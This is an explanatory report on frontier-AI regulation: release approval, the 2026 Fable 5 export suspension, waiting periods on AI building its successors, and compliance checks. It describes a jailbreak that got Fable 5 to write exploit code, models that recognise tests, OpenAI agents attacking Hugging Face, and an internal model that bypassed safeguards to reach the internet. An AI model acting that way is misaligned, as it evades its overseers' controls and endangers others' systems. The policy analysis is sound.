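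American states have concentrated on disclosure. Amodei describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as transparency laws, meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Such a law can expose a company that hides a bad result, but disclosure alone doesn't let a state block a release. Anthropic published a federal legislative proposal on testing alongside Amodei's essay. At about that time, the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka wrote that Congress was still debating which statutory framework to give the executive branch.

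### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump's order, the government blocked a released model without any such statute. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

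Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reddie writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny to the House committee that Jassy had raised concerns.

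At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed an export licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

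Anthropic spent the next two weeks negotiating with officials and training a new classifier to block the technique described in Amazon's report. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day.

Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No law required that approval, yet for 18 days Anthropic could not offer the model without it. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, describe a letter of 30 June in which Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for later models. Anthropic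 also publicly committed to give officials expanded early access to models and safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research.

OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. At the government's request, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the administration had approved, but said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

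### What evidence did the government have?

Almost all the public evidence comes from Anthropic. On the night of the letter, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had not specified its national security concern and had given the company only verbal evidence of a possible bypass. Anthropic then tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon findings. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, attackers could easily get elsewhere whatever the suspension denied them.

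Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it is also the source for the claim that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Outsiders can't compare the two accounts without seeing the government's evaluation.

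The evidence for lifting the controls was also narrow, because it covered only one known jailbreak (a way to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic expects people to find other jailbreaks and thinks a model that nobody can jailbreak is probably impossible. If a regulator makes approval depend on blocking the latest known jailbreak, it may have to repeat the process each time somebody finds another.

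Anthropic's comparison with weaker models resembles OpenAI's clause on competitors, since both measure a model's danger by how much it adds to existing dangers. If a regulator accepted the comparison as sufficient, the least protected model on the market would set the standard for the others. A regulator that rejected it would have to explain why it blocked one model but left others with the same ability on sale. Anthropic warned that applying the June standard to every company would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

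Export controls were also poorly suited to the danger. A criminal of any nationality can use a jailbreak, but the order covered only foreigners. It affected American users only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Officials can track a machine by its serial number, but they can't track a chatbot's answer that way.

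### Could anyone contest the decision?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment period that precedes an ordinary regulation, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Just Security notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said the bureau doesn't need their formal sign-off to send a letter.

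The legal basis was open to dispute. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick relied on a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He also cited a rule on military-intelligence uses, but according to the Harvard Law Review he did not explain which of those uses the models made possible. According to the same commentary, Anthropic has a plausible defence because the export rules exempt software that its maker has already distributed widely. Reddie sees a more basic difficulty, because the two models' weights never left the United States and lawyers disagree about whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as exporting it.

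Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) doubted that the order would survive if Anthropic challenged it in court, while Lawfare thought the government's case was at least plausible on its face. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which was probably quicker than suing. Chamberlain Hrdlicka pointed out that the order left no time to sue before it took effect.

Congress could only ask questions. A bipartisan group of House members wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to demand a legal justification for the export controls, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls*. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies.

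Anthropic does not object to a government veto as such, but it wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would have required the government to state its reasons, and the company might have shown within days that other models had the same capabilities. But the letter took effect within hours, and if a jailbreak really had given the public a dangerous new weapon, a process that began with a hearing would have been too slow. A statute could allow a short emergency suspension but require published reasons and a review soon afterwards.

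### A veto doesn't make the test better

The earlier invented example of evaluation awareness can also illustrate what requiring government approval adds. When dangerous models recognised the test half the time, 955 of the 1,000 models passed, including 55 dangerous ones. The 45 models that failed were all dangerous.

If an agency approves every model that passes the test, it lets through the same 55 dangerous models as a developer who honestly follows the test result. The agency also blocks the 45 that fail. How much this helps depends on how many of those 45 developers would have released anyway, because of commercial pressure or because they disputed the result.

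Suppose instead that the developer has the burden of proof, and the agency refuses any model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. A model that passes the tests has a 5.8% chance, so the agency refuses all 955. This keeps every dangerous model off the market, along with all 900 safe ones. The stricter burden changes the outcome even though the agency knows no more about any model than the developer did. Under pressure from industry or a geopolitical rival, the agency could also raise its limit to 6% and approve all 955.

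Requiring approval could also improve the evidence somewhat. In the economic models of approval regulation that Carpenter and Ezell summarise, firms test more than they otherwise would when the regulator's standard is higher than their own. The regulator can also dictate how to run the tests. Apollo Research had three days to examine a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra, and an agency with a veto could insist on three months. The agency could also demand a version without safety training and choose how to score refusals. These powers would help with weak elicitation and with tests that a developer picks to suit itself. They would help much less with a model that recognises the test, because the agency would be running similar tests on the same model.

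### Which company should the rule bind?

Requiring government approval before a frontier model's release regulates the company that builds the general-purpose model. Many people would rather regulate the model's uses, for example by setting safety standards for a company that turns it into a tool for writing clinical notes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) uses game theory to show how regulating uses instead can leave the final product less safe than having no rule at all.

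The game has two companies, a developer and an application company that adapts its model, and they move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the application company or both.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds some safety into the model and pays for it.
4. The application company sees what the developer has done, adds more safety or none, and pays for what it adds.
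5. The companies share the revenue, which is higher the safer the final product is.

Either company can walk away, and then both get nothing. In the simplest version safety is the product's only quality. Suppose that revenue equals the final safety level, that the companies split it evenly, and that each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Each then earns

profit = ½ × (final safety) − (own contribution)²

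Without a rule, each company adds 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.50, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. If the regulator requires at least 0.38 from the application company and nothing from the developer, the developer can stop paying for safety, knowing that the application company must make up the difference or leave the market. The developer's share of the revenue falls by 0.06, from 0.25 to 0.19, but it saves 0.0625 in costs, so its profit rises slightly. The application company still makes a small profit, so it stays in the market, and the product's safety level falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

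| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Application company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the application company | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the application company | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the application company | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

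With these numbers, a minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer prefers to carry on as before. A minimum of 0.50 or more can't push safety below the unregulated level. The harmful minimums lie between these two values, a little weaker than what the companies would have done anyway. Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful minimum exists for every fixed split that gives both companies some of the revenue.

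In the last row, a rule on both companies doubles the safety level and raises both companies' profits. They could have agreed to this without a regulator, but neither could trust the other to keep to it. Once the developer had paid for its share, the application company would earn more by adding less safety than it had promised. The rule makes the promise binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies call for regulation of their industry.

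The model makes strong assumptions. It treats safety as a single number that the regulator can see and nobody can fake, which assumes away the difficulty with testing AI models. It also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, so the companies want some safety even without a rule, and that companies either obey the rule or leave. It includes only one developer, with no competitor at home or abroad. A second version adds performance as another quality, and its simulations show the same effect, but neither version uses data from a real industry. The result is a good reason to doubt a law that covers only the uses of AI, but a legislature can't use it to decide how high to set the standard for a frontier developer.

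### Capture, favouritism and hidden use

Because approval would be valuable to AI companies, critics worry that the agency granting it may come to serve the companies it oversees, which political scientists call capture. Amodei's preferred example, the FAA, supports this concern. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX after delegating much of the checking to Boeing, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA did ground the aircraft after the second crash, so its power to reverse an approval mattered as much as the approval itself. Private testers that AI developers choose and pay would have a similar conflict of interest, unless the government assigned them to companies and checked their work.

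Requiring approval can also protect established companies from competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's proposal would revive the accusation that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Carpenter and Ezell think approval may work best in an industry with few firms, because a regulator can watch them all. But the cost of approval can help keep the number of firms small. Amodei's threshold of computing power would exempt small developers, though fewer of them as training runs grow. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall below the threshold.

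The fear of political misuse is harder to answer after June. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, and Forecast International wrote of "bad blood" between the company and the officials involved. This does not prove that the suspension was a punishment, and the administration also restricted OpenAI's release, which suggests a wider concern about hacking. But because the government kept its assessment private, it could not show that it had treated Anthropic fairly. Amodei would limit the veto to his four areas of risk and wants protections against favouritism. One such protection would be to publish the government's reasons and let a court review them, though judges tend to defer to the executive on national security.

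Favouritism can also mean approving too much. Abiri argues that governments, too, relax rules when they fear losing a race. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, described the June order as watered down before its release, and Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Under an approval requirement, elected politicians and their appointees would decide on releases instead of a company's board. They answer to more people than a board does, but they also have a rival.

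Approval before release also doesn't cover what companies do with their models before then. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test, so a rule on public release would not have stopped them. A regulator could require approval for training or internal deployment, but it would then need to know when a company's staff had started using a new model, what they were using it for, and with what safeguards. It could measure the computing power used for training without access to the company's records, but it would need those records to see how staff were using the model.

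A national government cannot make a developer abroad submit a model for testing before training or release. An American agency could forbid companies to sell a dangerous foreign model in the United States, but Americans could still download the weights if the developer published them. Anthropic's tests show this difficulty on a small scale. While Fable 5 was offline, Kimi K2.7 could still find the flaws described in Amazon's report and produce the same exploit.

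## Limits on using AI to build its successors

A company can use a model to build a better one long before it needs permission to release either. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its next generation.

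In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, which in turn build their own. The process is "full" when no human takes part. Amodei says AI can't do that yet but may be able to soon. The main fear is loss of control. A fault in one model could carry over into the next before anyone found it, and after several rounds people might no longer understand the result well enough to correct it.

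### Pauses, bans and speed limits

A full pause would stop companies from training more capable models. Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But in his November essay, he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely.

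In June, Anthropic had floated "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause development, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties, according to Scientific American. All the leading companies would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included everyone who matters.

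Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. Such a ban could leave today's models alone, but officials would have to judge before a training run whether the run was likely to produce a prohibited system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested a looser limit on 30 November. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, society would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and require new safeguards before systems cross each successive threshold.

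Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping AI development. AI company employees called for it in an open letter in July 2026, and in September Amodei proposed a three-step plan:

1. Each company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside it with access close to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
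3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

In his November essay, he turns this into five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside them. The law would also set a speed limit on AI development, both to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to control the pace of frontier AI more generally.

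A legislature could limit the use of AI to build its successors in two ways. It could set a capability threshold, so that restrictions begin once AI can do a specified part of AI research. Or it could require a fixed waiting period after training, during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei favours the waiting period and, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, with safety work exempt.

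### What a wait would cost

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The wait would slow a company most if it did no work on the next generation of models until the latest model had waited w days. If each generation takes T days to build, the full cycle would then take T + w days, and the rate of progress would fall to T/(T + w) of what it was.

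In practice, the company's staff and older models would keep working during the wait. The last column of this table assumes that they work at half the full pace. All the figures are illustrative.

| Time to build a generation | Wait | Speed lost if all work stops | Speed lost if work continues at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 14 days | 7% | 4% |
| 180 days | 60 days | 25% | 14% |
| 180 days | 90 days | 33% | 20% |
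| 30 days | 14 days | 32% | 19% |
| 30 days | 60 days | 67% | 50% |
| 30 days | 90 days | 75% | 50% |

In the last row, the company would finish its next model after 60 days, before the wait on the previous one ended. If older models were nearly as useful as the new one, even a 90-day wait would slow the company very little.

Nobody outside the companies knows which value of T is realistic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October. T is one or two months if each model was a new generation, and longer if they were versions of the same generation.

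The wait puts a firmer limit on the self-improvement loop. If every new model has to wait 90 days before it helps build another, AI can go through only about four generations a year in which each model builds the next, however fast the models work. A 14-day wait would allow 26. A waiting period slows development only slightly while each generation takes six months, but much more if AI shortens that to a few weeks. The rule doesn't require anyone to measure how much AI has sped up the research.

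The delay is only useful if somebody studies the model during it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei's view that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. That is true, but two weeks is short for an investigation. METR recently spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A study of that length would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

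A fixed wait also ends on schedule whatever the researchers find. Amodei's proposal doesn't rely on tests for the minimum wait, but an agency would need grounds to extend it, and those would probably include test results.

### Measuring how much of the research AI does

A capability threshold would delay companies only once the danger was close, but regulators would need a good estimate of how much AI contributes to research. Writers from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, have proposed such a threshold and discussed some of the evidence on the blog Noahpinion. In one experiment they cite, AI models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The result is impressive, but the experiment covered only one problem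 and two people, and the writers grant that such data can't show when AI will be able to do all of the research.

In September, Anthropic published an index meant to measure its progress towards automation. It tracks the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude carries out a complex task from start to finish on a simple instruction, under human supervision. The share was about 26% in August 2026, up from almost zero in February. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, citing the Washington Post, reports that a version of Claude rated the work on a scale developed by an outside AI company and people then checked the results. Anthropic said it had no case of Claude working fully autonomously.

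The index does not measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, the whole would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. But Claude also helps people with the work they lead, so the real effect could be much larger. The 26% figure is useful as an early public disclosure, but a company could easily manipulate such an index if a legal duty depended on it. If a law imposed restrictions at 30%, for example, the company could stay below the limit by having an employee direct one step of a task that Claude would otherwise lead.

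Other simple measures are no better. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, points out that the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code is hard to explain by faster coding alone if other work were a strict bottleneck, because faster coding could then raise the amount of code only so far. The other work may have sped up too, or engineers may write more code for each useful result. Staff estimates are also unreliable. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, partly because its staff survey had problems with sample size, wording and framing. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated this as very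 weak evidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough public attempt at an estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, examining data on training, computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

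METR's main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It also made a broader judgement about progress on well-defined tasks:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
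| METR, from the index with newer unreleased models added | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 times (range 1.3 to 3) |

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks its figure might be too high because the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison.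 The figure could also be too low if automating more of the research speeds it up further. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but has little confidence in that finding.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is a problem for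 public measurement, because the evidence that best shows how fast AI is improving itself may also show rivals how to do it.

Anthropic's reporting shows why the exact number could matter. In its public August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still below a factor of two. METR read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public statement was defensible, but METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

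Anthropic's threshold is also a doubling, with two years of progress made in one, and the company declared it met in November. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it after she read her colleagues' report. But METR compared current progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's definition uses the rate from 2018 to 2024. It also matters whether the threshold counts all of the acceleration or only AI's part. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the rate to 1.8 times its earlier level. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.6.

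If a law imposed heavy burdens on a company once its progress had sped up by a factor of two, lawyers could use the same report to argue that the company had or had not reached that threshold. The estimate is too imprecise for this legal trigger even if companies don't game it. A legislature could choose a lower threshold, such as 1.3, but the law would then also catch companies whose progress had sped up for ordinary reasons.

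Measuring automation without automatically triggering limits would be less contentious. Apollo Research has called for reports to the government on how much of the self-improvement loop companies have automated, according to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*. These reports would give officials better information but would not slow companies down.

### What counts as a new model, the frontier or safety work?

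To enforce a waiting period, an inspector would need to know when training ended and what the company did with the model afterwards. Both can be checked from records, without relying on how the model behaves in a test. But somebody has to decide which models and uses the rule covers. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's rule as covering any model that "advances the frontier" and research aimed at improving future models. It will sometimes be unclear whether a model or a research project fits these descriptions.

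A waiting period is hard to apply to a company that trains continuously and updates its model every day. If every update counts as a new model, each version is replaced before its wait ends. If only large updates count, the company can avoid the wait by making many small ones. A law could require a new wait once the total computing power spent since the last version that completed a wait passes a limit. This would be easier to check than a capability test, although companies would try to get more improvement out of less computing power.

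The law would also have to define when the wait starts. Developers save versions of a model during training, and a version from a week before the end may be almost as good as the final one. A rule that only covers finished models would let researchers use the unfinished version, or let the company put off the wait by keeping the training run officially open. The law would therefore have to bar research use during training too. It would also need to cover distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Otherwise a company could use the waiting model to produce training data for a smaller one, which could start research at once because it would not itself advance the frontier.

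"Advances the frontier" could mean better than the company's own best model or better than anyone's. Under the second meaning, only the leader has to wait, and companies behind it can use their new models immediately to catch up. That might appeal to people who want to discourage racing, but it would also reward a company for being judged slightly worse than its rival. Either meaning requires comparing capabilities, which brings back the problems of saturated benchmarks and developers choosing their own tests. A model could score the same as its predecessor on a general index and still be much better at AI research. Applying the rule to every new model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would avoid the comparison, but would also delay models that pose little danger.

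Exempting safety work makes sense because the point of waiting is to study the model and improve its safeguards, but much research serves both safety and capability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. This method grew partly out of alignment research and then helped make chatbots commercially useful. Better detection of cheating by models also gives developers a cleaner signal for training more capable ones. The experiment in which Claude outperformed two human researchers was also a safety project, and an AI that can run such a project could probably run other research projects.

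These limits are also hard to apply to ordinary engineering. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. If an engineer uses a new model to make the company's data centres run more efficiently, every later training run benefits, though the engineer may not think of the work as research on future models.

A strict law could bar all internal use except for projects on a list that an outside assessor approves in advance. This would be much harder to evade than an exemption that the company interprets itself. The assessor could also watch for suspicious changes. Anthropic said in September that it had recently devoted about 6% of its research computing power to safety work, so the assessor would have reason to question a jump to 40% during each waiting period. To establish how the company had really used the computing power, the assessor would need access to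 logs and perhaps to the chips themselves.

A company can exploit these definitions, but doing so leaves a trace, such as a relabelled project or a training run kept open. A waiting period is therefore easier to enforce than a threshold on AI's contribution to research, as long as someone outside the company applies the definitions.

### The voluntary pauses of 2026

Companies have already slowed some of their work without a law requiring it. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. It says the pause hurt its competitive position. Outsiders could see whether OpenAI released new models, but they had only the company's statement as evidence that it had paused training.

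In November, in addition to the release pause and the six-week delay in pretraining, Anthropic pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to alignment, security and safeguards. According to Amodei, no incident prompted the training delay, and Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

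A six-week delay is as long as three 14-day waits, but it moves the schedule back only once, whereas a waiting period applies to every generation. A company that delays pretraining can also keep improving its existing models through further training, so the delay may slow its progress by less than six weeks.

The public can confirm the pause on releases but not when Anthropic would otherwise have started pretraining. An outsider with good access can learn more about training dates, as METR did when it reported when three unreleased models finished training. But METR's assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised, and it covered the period before the November measures. Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, even the evaluators may have trouble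 confirming that a company has kept to a waiting period.

### Too weak, self-serving or premature?

Mowshowitz approves of much in Amodei's plan but doubts that it would constrain companies effectively. He can't see how to specify a risk report that would be hard for a company such as xAI or Meta to game, and he notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for Californian law alongside its own policy. He also thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. On that timeline, a rule that slows a company by at most 7% would delay it by less than a month. Boaz Barak, an AI researcher at OpenAI, believes that keeping humans in control would require a cap on the rate of progress, but according to Mowshowitz, Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

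Others suspect Anthropic's motives. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) argues that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's November proposals. He thinks rules that only large companies can afford to follow would let those companies shut out competitors, and that Amodei doesn't say how to control the officials who would enforce the rules. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic's June appeal was a genuine call to slow down.

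The charge applies more to audits and legal paperwork than to the waiting period, which most burdens the company with the best new model and doesn't affect a small company that never builds one. The leading company might still welcome a rule that made all its closest rivals wait too. Anthropic has accepted a 14-day wait before anyone required it to, but that is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose, and Anthropic can drop the rule at any time. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says the wait may get longer.

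Another objection is that nobody has shown the danger to be real. President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's call to slow down. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, and its estimate of a doubling applies to well-defined tasks. Faster progress on those tasks does not prove that AI will soon build its successors alone, or that people would lose control if it did. Anthropic wrote in June that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". A commentary published by the Council on Foreign Relations, however, argues that Anthropic has understated both the risks and the barriers to controlling the technology.

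METR's evidence justifies measuring the loop and keeping records of how companies use new models. It gives less support for any particular waiting period, and neither Amodei's 60 to 90 days nor Anthropic's 14 days follows from a published estimate of how long it takes to find a dangerous fault. A legislature could start with a short wait and lengthen it as the time between model generations shrinks, though competitors would press it to shorten the wait instead.

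That pressure is already visible among American companies. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The day before Amodei's essay, the company's AI division, Google DeepMind, credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains. OpenAI has asked for common industry standards so that a company that takes longer to test and secure its systems does not lose out to faster rivals. A federal waiting period would bind Google and Anthropic but not developers in China.

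## Checking compliance by other means than model tests

A developer's chips, electricity use, computer logs and staff can all provide evidence of whether it is keeping a rule. Verification is the means by which an outsider establishes this, and much of it doesn't depend on how a model behaves in a test. The methods differ in how well they work today and in which rules they suit:

| Method | Can an inspector use it today? | Rules it suits best |
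|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Partly, if sellers and data-centre owners open their records | A limit on computing power, at home or between states |
| Satellite images and power use | Yes, for large sites | An agreement between states |
| Signed training records with spot checks | No, most of the tools are still designs | A limit on training runs, or government approval before training |
| Classifying workloads as training or use | Not reliably | A limit on training |
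| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if the company agrees | A waiting period, or government approval of internal deployment |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Yes, where the law protects them | Any rule, alongside other evidence |

### Counting chips

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The amount of computation in a training run is

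operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in a number format that developers commonly use for training, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that speed. Suppose a law capped every training run at 10^26 operations, the level above which California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model. A developer with 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach the cap. An inspector who counted those chips on 1 January would know, without seeing any code, that the developer could not break the cap before mid-October.

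A chip count only gives an upper limit on how much computation a developer could have used for training. A developer with 100,000 H100s could break the cap in 29 days, or use the same chips all year to answer customers' questions. The upper limit also rises if the developer installs faster chips or switches to a less precise number format, which can roughly double an H100's speed.

A developer could cheat by leaving chips out of its declaration, renting more under another company's name, or linking several sites that each seem too small to matter. Small errors matter when the inspector is counting a whole country's chips. About 32,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. If a state declared a million of these chips, an inventory off by just over 3% could miss enough for a forbidden run.

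Few companies design advanced AI chips, so their sales records are a good place to start tracing chips, but buyers can resell the chips or rent them out. IFP (the Institute for Progress) recommends that the Commerce Department's export control bureau track sales of American chips. A domestic regulator could also demand inventories from data-centre owners and punish false ones.

### Buildings, power and heat

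A foreign government usually can't demand an inventory of chips, but it can look for the data centres that house them. A data centre draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling and other equipment. The 32,000 undeclared chips would need about 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes use. Satellite images can show construction work, electrical substations and cooling equipment, and infrared sensors can detect waste heat.

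IFP wants American intelligence agencies to combine such images with intercepted communications, human sources and records of the chip supply chain. It compares this to how these agencies track nuclear material to support the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Even a perfect method for checking declared data centres would be of little use if the other side had a large undeclared one.

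Power use gives a rough idea of how much equipment is running but not what it is computing. A data centre that selects advertisements can look much like one that trains a language model. A state could also hide a training site inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, generate power on site, or spread the chips over many small sites, though this last option slows training because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

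### Re-running part of a training run

If an inspector can get into a data centre, records of the computation can show much more. Yonadav Shavit proposed a detailed system for this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from DeepMind. It would work roughly like this:

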